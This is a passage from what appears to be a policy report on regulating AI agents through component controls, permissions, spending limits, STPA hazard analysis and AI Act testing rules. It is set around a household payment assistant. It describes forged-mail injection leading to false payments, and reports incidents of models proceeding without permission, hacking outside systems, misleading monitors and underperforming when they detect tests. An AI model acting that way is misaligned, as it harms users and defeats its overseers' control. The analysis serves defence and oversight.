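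The best reply starts from their own concession that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content, are easier to handle once, in the model, than in every product built on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also criticise rules centred on models, add that a tendency to deceive may develop during training, before there is any use to regulate, and that most users couldn't detect it. A law that applied only when a model was used for a regulated activity would come too late if the model was already dangerous inside the company that trained it.

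The AI Act is also less focused on isolated artifacts than the criticism suggests. Annex XIII mentions tools, the Code lists access to physical systems as a source of risk, and the draft guidelines cover foreseeable uses. The complaint about timing still applies, because most duties under the act depend on facts about a model or product when its provider supplies it, and a customer can add tools the next day.

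So the criticism is strongest for ordinary agents whose danger comes from their connections, and weakest for a model that would be dangerous in almost any system. A legislator could keep a model or developer trigger for such models and rely on activity rules for ordinary agents. The FCA's position is a working example of the approach Gardhouse and colleagues recommend, but it depends on finance already having a licensing system. A company may need a licence to offer to manage the family's money, but there is no similar licence for opening their front door. If the assistant lets in a burglar, contract and tort law may decide, only afterwards, who pays for the loss.

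## Designing controls for individual components

No licence exists for companies that offer to open people's front doors, but a regulator can still set requirements for the lock, the payment tool or the model, whoever puts them together. Such component-level controls suit some parts much better than others. A part is a good candidate if the answer to these five questions is yes:

1. Can an inspector identify it?
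2. Would the harm be impossible, or much harder, without it?
3. Is it hard to replace?
4. Do only a few suppliers control it?
5. Can a rule stop most dangerous uses without stopping too many harmless ones?

Some invented figures show why replacement and harmless uses matter so much. Suppose people use a tool a million times a year and 100 of those uses are harmful. A filter stops 90% of the harmful uses and wrongly stops 1% of the others. It therefore blocks 90 harmful uses and about 10,000 harmless ones. If 80% of the people it rightly blocks switch to an unfiltered substitute, the number of harmful uses it prevents falls to

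h × d × (1 − s) = 100 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 18,

where h is the number of harmful uses, d the share that the filter stops and s the share that goes ahead with a substitute. The 10,000 harmless users still bear the full cost.

The possibility that users will replace a component matters less for accidents, because a family that wants its bills paid doesn't want to lose money. But people do replace components that annoy them, and a payment tool that constantly asks for confirmation may lose customers to one that requires none.

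The answers below are judgements, and they depend on which harm the regulator has in mind.

| Part | Identifiable? | Needed for the harm? | Hard to replace? | Few suppliers? | Harmless uses easy to spare? | Worth controlling by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, until someone alters them | Usually | Only while no similar weights are public | Yes, for the most advanced | Rarely | Yes, before release |
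| Scaffolds | Hard to tell from other software | For long tasks | No | No | Rarely | No |
| General tools (browser, code runner) | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | No, but their permissions are |
| Specialised tools (payments, DNA orders) | Yes | Often | Depends on the service behind them | Often | Often | Usually |
| Memory | Hard, since any file can serve | For delayed attacks | No | No | Partly | No, but the handling of stored data is |
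| Actuators | Yes | For direct physical harm | Depends on the equipment | Sometimes | Depends on the equipment | Yes, for dangerous equipment |

Restricting access to the weights of one developer's model may only delay a patient attacker by about 3 to 12 months, because open-weight models are estimated to be that far behind the most advanced closed ones. The delay can still be valuable if others use it to repair software or prepare defences.

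Controls on a specialised tool can target the connector or the service behind it. The connector is a small program, and a blocked user can find or write another. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so writing a replacement is probably getting easier. But every connector to the family's bank account needs the bank to carry out the payment, which makes the bank a much better place for a control. Some cryptocurrency transfers don't offer this advantage, because they involve no bank that could refuse or reverse them.

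Supply can be concentrated even when anyone can publish a tool. In Stein's data, servers from registered companies offer about 5% of the tools but account for 58% of downloads. A rule that bound only those companies would cover much of today's use, though it would do little to stop someone determined to avoid it.

### Safeguards in the model

Refusal training and filtered training data protect every product that uses the model, but they miss harmful uses that look ordinary, such as writing the phishing email that carries a malicious attachment. They also have no effect on other models, and someone with the weights may be able to remove the refusals with further training.

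An instruction in the model's input is an even weaker control. IMDA recommends blocking a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it, and building required steps into the workflow in order instead of asking the agent to follow them. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules. Harmful content, for example, takes so many forms that a model may detect it better than a list of forbidden words.

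### Permissions that are narrow and expire

IMDA recommends limiting an agent to the access its task requires. It also recommends that permissions normally expire after a set time or session, that the agent be unable to pass them on, and that users be unable to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

In the household, this could mean permission to pay the electricity company up to €200 within the next hour. If the assistant needs that permission once a month, it is active for about one hour in 720, and a thief who steals the credential at another time can't use it. The payee restriction also blocks payment of the forged invoice from the unknown firm. The assistant could still pay the electricity company twice, or pay a bill the family meant to dispute, because the permission allows both.

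Narrow permissions are harder to set for tasks that change as they proceed. IMDA notes that most current systems use fixed permissions, while an agent's needs may depend on the context and the stage of its task. These systems also work poorly when an agent serves several people with different access rights, or creates further agents to do part of the work.

Convenience tends to make permissions last longer. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. This seems backwards, because a command can do more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by requiring new approval if an already approved command includes a suspicious addition.

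### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

A person who had to approve every step would soon stop reading the requests. IMDA suggests requiring human approval only for actions such as permanent deletion, payments and messages to outsiders, and for unusual behaviour.

Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

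This focuses human attention where it is most useful, but undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back in a minute, but the impostor may already have copied files.

Approval also fails when people agree to everything, as most participants did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. IMDA recommends watching for reviewers who rarely reject anything or who answer very quickly. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is usually right. A regulator could get better evidence by requiring the deployer to occasionally insert a request that a careful reviewer would reject. If nobody is available to review a request, the system should refuse it by default.

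Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for approval by making an action reversible. For example, they can keep deleted files for a set period, as Railway now does when software requests a deletion. This prevents permanent loss from a mistaken deletion, but it doesn't help when a system sends an email or opens a door that someone then walks through.

### Spending limits

A spending limit restricts the loss even when the model is completely deceived. It has to apply to the total as well as to each payment, since an assistant limited to €100 per payment could send €99 twenty times. With a total limit of €500 a month, the family can lose at most €500 before checking the monthly statement. They could lose more if they install a second payment tool with its own limit, so the bank should apply the limit to the account.

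IMDA describes a stricter control at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and limits the total it may transfer. Separate secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The limit is the total of base salaries plus a margin, so a small overpayment could still get through. Staying within the limit also doesn't show that each employee received the right amount, which takes a separate check.

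### Separating and deleting stored data

Terminal 3 also keeps salaries and bank details inside the secure hardware and gives the agent only reference codes, so an attacker who tricks the agent can't extract account numbers from it. The agent can still use the hardware to carry out an action that is permitted but wrong.

For the household assistant, separation could mean keeping the family's own instructions in one store and notes from incoming mail in another, with the payment tool reading only the first. A stranger's false note about the landlord's bank then couldn't directly affect a payment. But if the model reads the note and rewrites it as an instruction from the family, the payment tool can read it too. The scaffold therefore has to record where each note came from and keep that label when the model copies or summarises it.

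How an organisation fills a separate memory store also matters. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gave its public chatbot its own memory so that outsiders could not reach internal records. The company's internal agents select what goes into that memory, so one mistake could still expose a private record.

Deleting an assistant's stored notes limits how long a planted or mistaken note can do harm. If notes expire after 30 days, a false note from March can't affect a payment in November, but the assistant will also lose a correct note about the landlord's new account. Deleting the original may not be enough, because the assistant could have copied its contents into a summary, a document or a scheduled task. Expiry also doesn't prevent harm if the assistant acts on the note before it is deleted.

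### Identifying agents to the services they use

If the assistant logs in to the bank with the family's password, the bank may not be able to tell the assistant's actions from the family's. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, linked to a responsible person or department. Records should also show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user.

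The bank could then apply a lower limit to the agent, block it without locking out the family, and trace a disputed payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests so that sites can check where they came from. Identification makes an agent harder to impersonate but doesn't show whether it is acting sensibly. An assistant deceived by a forged invoice will still sign the payment correctly. An agent can also omit the signature and use a browser as a person would, so services have to decide how to treat automated visitors that don't identify themselves.

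### Classifying tools by what they allow

A rule that listed payment tools by name would soon be out of date, and a supplier could avoid it by releasing the same tool under another name. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes classifying agents by the actions they can carry out. It presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which Singapore's government technology agency developed for organisations that manage many agents. The framework's "capabilities", which include making business transactions, running code and managing files, are closer to affordances.

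Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for classifying by action. First, many tools do the same thing, such as competing search services, and a single tool can do many things, such as GitHub's server, which can both read and change code. Second, classification by action lets an organisation put stricter controls on agents that can do more. Third, people without technical training can understand a risk such as "the agent can make payments" more easily than one tied to a product name.

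GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability. In two worked examples from Khoo and colleagues, an agent that researches topics on the web has 10 risks that need action, while one that builds and installs web apps has 25. The comparison overstates the difference between the agents, because the company in the second example also chose a lower threshold for taking a risk seriously. The paper reports no test of whether the framework reduces harm.

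The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar approach after a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* sorts tools by function into the three kinds that Stein later used: perception, reasoning and action. It also sorts agents by what their tools may change and whether they work in trusted surroundings:

| Surroundings | Read only | Limited changes | Unrestricted changes |
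|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieving documents from a chosen collection | Using one application through its own interface | Writing code in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a topic on the web | Using a browser | Controlling a whole computer |

The grid is useful to a drafter because the same tool can move between cells. If the family changes the mailbox tool from "read" to "read and send", its name stays the same but a stricter rule could apply. Workshop participants also suggested sorting tools by other criteria, including reversibility, the severity of possible harm, reliability and ease of monitoring. NIST notes that classifying tools by risk depends on the conditions of use, so a toolmaker may be unable to do it alone.

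People also need to agree on the categories. When experts checked the labels in Stein's census, their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.7 for perception, reasoning and action, but only 0.3 for whether a tool was general or narrow. A legal duty that depended on a tool being "general-purpose" would probably cause many disputes.

General-purpose tools are also hard to regulate, because a rule for every tool that can make a payment would cover every browser. A rule on the payment itself avoids this, and the bank could enforce it. But the bank can't enforce rules on actions that don't involve it, such as deleting a family's photographs.

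Classifying one action at a time can also miss dangerous combinations, such as reading private mail and sending messages to strangers. Khoo and colleagues list these combinations among the risks that may remain after an organisation has applied the controls. A regulator who uses action categories should therefore add rules for particular combinations.

### The frame or receiver of a firearm

US federal law treats the frame or receiver of a gun, which holds key parts of the firing mechanism, as a firearm in its own right. Licensed makers must mark it with a serial number, and licensed dealers must generally run a background check before selling it to a private buyer. Most barrels, triggers and stocks have no such requirements. A 1938 law had covered every part of a gun, but Congress narrowed the definition in 1968 because controlling each small part had proved impractical. The frame works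 as a point of control because an ordinary gun needs one, whether or not it is the most dangerous part.

Buyers then turned to unfinished frames, which they could complete at home with common tools. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns without serial numbers for federal tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the government extended its rules to some unfinished frames and kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the change against a general challenge in 2025. A control on one part therefore has to cover things that people can easily turn into that part.

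The definition also assumed that a single part would perform certain functions. The AR-15 rifle divides them between an upper and a lower section, and some judges found that neither section met the old definition. People drafting AI rules face the same problem if they name a "planning module" and developers move planning into the model.

Model weights are the closest AI equivalent to a gun's frame, since every system of this kind needs a model. But a frame is useful only in a gun, while the same weights can help with homework or an attack. Each gun also needs its own frame, whereas people can copy weights at almost no cost, so one leaked copy can serve any number of users. An identifying mark on the weights may not survive further training.

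### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. Members of an industry consortium have used a common screening protocol since 2009. Screening suits this component well because few customers can make long stretches of DNA themselves and most orders have nothing to do with dangerous organisms.

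Screening DNA orders fails if customers can find a supplier that screens badly. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so a customer can divide a dangerous sequence among several. A similar problem arises when someone spreads an attack over several AI accounts or models.

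Screening also relies on dangerous sequences resembling known ones. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could pass screening software. After an update, the software detected about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Controls based on similarity to known dangers need regular updates and will still miss some cases.

A payment service or a company that hosts a model could check customers and requests as DNA companies do. The comparison is imperfect because a DNA sequence contains much of the information needed to judge the order, while a request to send €180 doesn't show whether the invoice is real. DNA companies also have time to investigate before they ship, but a hosted model may have to answer in seconds. Once someone has downloaded a model with open weights, they can use it without sending the company any more requests to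 screen.

### Car parts certified under stated assumptions

According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, component makers often did not know how a vehicle would use their parts or what other systems those parts would work with. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, therefore lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", based on stated assumptions about the vehicle.

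Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes how the supplier documents its assumptions about the finished vehicle, such as timing limits and other safety mechanisms, and about the environment in which the part will work. The supplier derives safety requirements from these assumptions and shows that the part meets them. A safety manual then explains how the carmaker must install, configure and test the part.

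A component's certificate doesn't cover every use. Analog Devices, a chip maker, gives the example of a part it is developing and will certify for cameras. A carmaker who wants to use the part for radar must have it evaluated again, even if the part is unchanged. The same braking system may also need a lower safety rating in a farm vehicle than in a car, because the risk is different.

A payment tool for AI agents could have a similar certificate, with assumptions like these:

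- A named person approves every payment over €100.
- Text from unverified senders does not reach the model during a payment session.
- The bank applies one spending limit to all connected tools.

If the family later lets the assistant read strangers' mail while it pays bills, the second assumption becomes false and the certificate no longer covers their system. Such a certificate would give the toolmaker a clear duty without making it responsible for every possible combination.

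The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because the model, unlike a car part, has no complete specification. A carmaker also has engineers who check whether the assumptions hold, while a family connecting a lock probably won't read the manual. The payment tool could check some assumptions itself and stay disabled if, for example, the bank reports no spending limit. But it could not easily check where every sentence in the model's input came from.

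## Testing the complete system

A certificate for a payment tool is only as good as its assumptions about the rest of the system, so somebody still has to test the assembled assistant. Whether that is the seller, an outside laboratory or a regulator, the work has six steps:

1. Draw the boundary of the system.
2. List the losses that nobody will accept.
3. Find the actions that could lead to those losses.
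4. Choose the configurations to test.
5. Run the tests.
6. State the conditions under which the results hold.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT that builds on Leveson's work, covers the first three steps. Analysts use it to identify accidents that could be caused by broken parts or by interactions between working parts, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*).

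### Boundary and losses

Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. For the household assistant's seller, these include the chosen model, the scaffold, the memory, the supplied tools and the screen on which the family approves payments. The bank and the strangers who send email are outside the boundary.

A seller could use this advice to leave anything inconvenient out of the test, such as the lock the family bought elsewhere. A regulator can prevent this by defining the system's boundary in the rule, for example as everything the product's settings allow a user to connect.

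The analyst still has to consider conditions outside the system's boundary. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. The seller has to assume that some strangers will lie, even though it can't control what they write.

The family might decide that it cannot accept losing money, having private mail exposed, having an intruder in the house, or losing electricity because of an unpaid bill. The last one matters because, without it on the list, an assistant that never paid anything would look safe.

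The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as "money leaves the account for someone the family doesn't owe". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a part of the system at this stage. "The payment tool fails" would be one cause of the hazard, and starting with it would draw attention away from cases where the tool works perfectly. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that money may leave the account only for someone the family owes.

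### A payment made on a false instruction

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The family instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the payment tool, and the tool instructs the bank. Information flows the other way. The bank reports the balance, and the approval screen shows the family what the assistant is about to do. The assistant also gets information from the mailbox and the saved notes.

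STPA recognises four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe. Applied to the assistant's payments, they give these examples:

| Problem with the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The assistant doesn't pay a genuine electricity bill |
| It is given when it shouldn't be | The assistant pays the rent to an account that isn't the landlord's |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant pays a bill while the family is still disputing it |
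| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant keeps a monthly payment going after the contract ends |

The second row covers the payment made on a false instruction. Its example states the real situation, that the account isn't the landlord's, and leaves out what the assistant believes. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause, and the analyst looks for causes in the next step.

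To find them, the analyst works backwards from the payment. Each cause leads to a requirement and a test.

| Possible cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email said the landlord had changed banks, and the assistant saved this as a fact | Incoming mail can't change the details of a saved payee | Send the email on Monday and ask the assistant to pay the rent on Thursday |
| The assistant has no way to find out who owns the new account | The payment tool gets the owner's name from the bank before it pays | Use an account in another name |
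| The approval screen shows "Rent, €900" but not the new account number | The screen highlights any change of account | Count how many people approve the false payment |
| The assistant sends the right number, but an attacker who controls the payment tool replaces it | The bank shows the family the final number before it pays | Change the number after the assistant has sent it |

In the last row, the assistant does nothing wrong. The system would pass a test of the assistant's outputs alone, even though the money went to a thief.

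The seller must include the false payment in the analysis even though the bank already checks names. STPA is a worst-case method, so it includes unsafe actions that a safeguard should stop, in case the safeguard fails.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the older methods did and many more, at a much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so a regulator should want independent comparisons too. They also call the four categories provably complete, but that claim covers only the ways an instruction can be unsafe. An analyst can still fail to imagine a situation, and the method doesn't estimate how likely each situation is.

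The results can also become too numerous to manage. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios leading to a loss. Language models can help, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through a checklist of possible problems. But the tools that use them also need checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found several hazards in the software around the model. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system.

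### A million configurations

Suppose the assistant offers 20 tools that the family can switch on or off. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. Testing each one for a minute would take about two years. If each tool can also be set to "read only", the three settings per tool give about 3.5 billion configurations.

Testers can do much better by covering combinations of a few tools at a time. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each pair has four settings (both on, both off, only the first on, only the second on), and eight well-chosen configurations can cover all four settings of every pair.

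A tester can build such a set with eight configurations. Every tool is off in the first. Each tool is on in exactly four of the other seven, with a different four for each tool. There are 35 ways to choose four from seven, which is enough for 20 tools. Any two tools are on together in at least one configuration, because two groups of four chosen from seven must overlap. Each tool is also on in some configuration where the other is off, because the two groups differ.

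This set can still miss a hazard that needs three tools. Suppose the tools are on in these configurations:

| Tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | On | On | On | On | | | |
| Memory | On | On | | | On | On | |
| Payments | | | On | On | On | On | |

Each pair of components is switched on together twice, but all three are never on at once, so the tests would never include the case where an email leads to a saved note and the note then leads to a false payment.

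A ninth configuration with all 20 tools on would include this group of three, but it might not reveal the problem, because one of the other 17 tools might check payees' names and block the false payment. Many families would leave that tool off. A larger set of configurations can cover every on-off combination of every three tools, but it may still miss a hazard that depends on four.

The causes found with STPA are a good guide to which combinations to add. The first row of the table of causes involves the mailbox, memory and payments, so the tester should test those three together, with the name check both on and off.

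### What 300 trials without a failure show

Each configuration needs many trials because a model's behaviour varies. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

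An assistant that handled 1,000 tasks a year and failed at the 1% bound would fail about ten times a year. One with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials, so passing them all can't distinguish it from an assistant that never fails.

The bound also applies only to the configuration and mix of tasks in the test. If 30 of the 300 trials included an email from a stranger, the bound for those emails is about 10%. Testers also learn less from running the same 30 invoices ten times each than from running 300 different ones. And an attacker can choose the wording most likely to work and keep trying. Even if the chance of success stayed at 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

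### Checking a rule instead of sampling

Some rules can hold in every configuration, which reduces the amount of testing. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. It discloses this private information even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

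Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to find such problems, then turned the requirements into rules that software outside the model could enforce. One rule forbids sending anyone an email containing information that should be kept private from them. They wrote a simplified mathematical description of the tools and used a program to check every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people.

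This is stronger than a sample of trials because it covers every sequence within the limit, whatever the model does. But it applies only to the simplified description, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent. It also requires correct data labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the rule lets it through. Doshi and colleagues also think narrow agents are easier to secure than general ones.

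### Likely and capable configurations

The likely configuration is the one most customers will use, with default tools, ordinary permissions and the usual token budget. Testing it shows roughly how often customers will come to harm. The most capable plausible configuration has the best available scaffold, a large token budget and every tool a determined user could reasonably obtain. Testing it is better for finding out how much harm is possible, especially if the user intends harm.

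A regulator needs to test both the most capable configuration and the default one, because the most capable isn't always the most dangerous. With a large budget, the assistant might compare the new account number with last year's and notice the fraud. The default version, with a smaller budget, might not check. Testing only the capable version would then make the product seem safer than it is for most families, while testing only the default version could miss a way around the spending limit that takes hours of work to find.

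Capable-case tests also need a large enough computing budget. AISI points out that if a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The institute is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it identifies by checking whether extra computing time still lets the model solve harder tasks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies commonly include an intention to test models without underestimating their full capabilities.

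The rule also has to define "plausible". It could count any configuration that a user could assemble from public parts for less than €1,000. Without a definition, a supplier could dismiss every dangerous configuration as far-fetched, and an inspector could always demand another test.

### What a model developer can test

Appendix 3.2 of the AI Office's Code of Practice asks for both approaches. Providers that have signed the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the computing time, scaffold, tools and prompts, or by training the model further. At a minimum, they have to match two things:

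- the elicitation ability of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing
- the expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolds or access to tools

The first requirement sets the standard for capable-case testing, which depends on the harm. A lone fraudster may use a public scaffold, while a criminal group might pay engineers to improve one. The second requirement is closer to likely-case testing. The provider has to consider products that it plans or is considering for the model, as well as products that already use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

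A developer that knows customers connect similar models to mail and payments can't test its model only in a chat window. Tests with tools can reveal a lot before release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release the model.

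But a developer can't test for products that nobody has built yet, or for whatever a family later connects. The Code's documentation rules allow for this by requiring a provider to describe how its model is integrated into AI systems only as far as the provider is aware. The provider of an open-weight model may not know much about how it is integrated.

Time also limits how many configurations a team can test. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods of evaluation, which is enough for 20 configurations if each takes a day. Developers could help the companies that use their models by publishing the configurations they tested. The household assistant's seller could then see whether anyone had tested mail, memory and payments together.

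In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) proposes reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk areas. This would save money, but it could miss an ordinary assistant whose danger comes from what it is connected to. Vanschoren also warns that fixed benchmarks may not detect unforeseen interactions, and recommends adding red-teaming, in which people try to cause failures, and monitoring after release.

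### When the test differs from use

The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. It suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real one. For example, a test mailbox might contain 20 tidy messages, while the family's has 20,000. A simulated bank may respond faster than a real one, and a paid tester may read the approval screen more carefully than a tired parent.

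A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. The Code treats it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A model that believes it is being tested could also behave more carefully, or more recklessly, as some Claude models did in 2026 when they mistook real systems for simulations.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further work. Evaluators can also use signs of recognition to adjust a result. If the assistant showed such signs in 60 of 300 trials, the other 240 give an upper bound of about 1.2% instead of 1%. This small change assumes that the evaluator can tell when the model has recognised a test. A model may recognise one without mentioning it, so the number of trials that resemble real use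 could be far below 240.

More realistic tests help, but they can be dangerous. An assistant that can spend real money during a test may lose it, and a capable model with internet access may attack outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then suspended research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored code execution in a more restricted form and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

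OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. A sealed environment protects outsiders but can't show how a model behaves on the real internet, so testers should make the environment more realistic in stages. The household assistant's tester could start with a simulated bank, then use a real account with €50 in it and payees who work for the tester. The lock could be on a dummy door in the laboratory.

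### Stating the conditions in a safety case

A test report can easily lose its conditions as people pass it on. "No failures in 300 trials with these tools and this model" becomes "the assistant is safe". A safety case keeps the claim, the evidence and the assumptions together. For the household assistant, part of one might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1% of false instructions lead to a payment | No failures in 300 trials, each with a different false instruction | Real fraudsters use similar methods, and the model and tools are the same |
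| The family can lose at most €500 a month | The bank refused every test payment above the limit | The assistant can't reach another account |
| The family notices a false payment within a day | People in a trial responded to the bank's alerts | Someone in the family reads the alerts |

An inspector can challenge each assumption separately. If the assistant's browser has a saved password for a second bank, the second claim fails, but the trials supporting the first may still be sound. The case also shows which later changes would require another test.

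OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents, called safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines covered only this kind of training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its release to customers.

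At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It relies on several layers of protection so that one can prevent harm if another fails. A safety case should state how independent these layers are. If a sandbox fails once in 100 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in ten, both will fail together once in 1,000 attempts only if their failures are unrelated. Failures can be related, as when Mythos 5 attacked real systems and the reasoning that led it to do so also misled the monitor that read it.

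A company that writes its own safety case also has an obvious interest in accepting it. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
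- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors couldn't have detected them. A good safety case makes such dependencies explicit.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. The post also argues that the assessors have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. These first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so a company that built the household assistant on one of these models would still need its own case for the mailbox, the memory and the bank connection.

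## Changes after approval and duties shared among suppliers

Suppose the household assistant passes its 300 trials in June. In July the seller lets families switch off the approval screen for payments under €200, because customers find it tedious. The model is the same, and the June test report is still accurate. But if the model proposes five false payments in every 1,000 and people used to catch three of them, five now go through instead of two.

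New tools, data sources, permissions and surroundings can have the same effect as weaker human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending-machine business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when it ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it ordered live fish, gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000.

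### What the AI Act counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new assessment.

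Whether a change requires a new assessment depends heavily on what the provider wrote down at the start. Suppose a company sells a version of the assistant that ranks job applicants, and later adds a tool that reads their social media posts. If the original assessment covered that tool, adding it requires no new assessment. If it didn't, and the posts make the rankings less accurate, the company probably needs one. Providers therefore have a reason to list every change they can think of. An authority should accept a listed change only with evidence about its effects, since an entry such as "any web tool" would otherwise exempt tools that nobody had tested.

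An ordinary household assistant may not be high-risk. If it isn't, it has no conformity assessment to repeat, however many tools the family adds.

EU machinery law defines changes more directly in terms of hazard. Its definition covers unplanned physical or digital changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk and therefore require certain new protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, except a private person who modifies a machine for their own use.

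The European Commission also uses computation to assess changes to general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Attaching a browser requires no training, so it does not reach this threshold.

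Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### Agents that choose their tools while running

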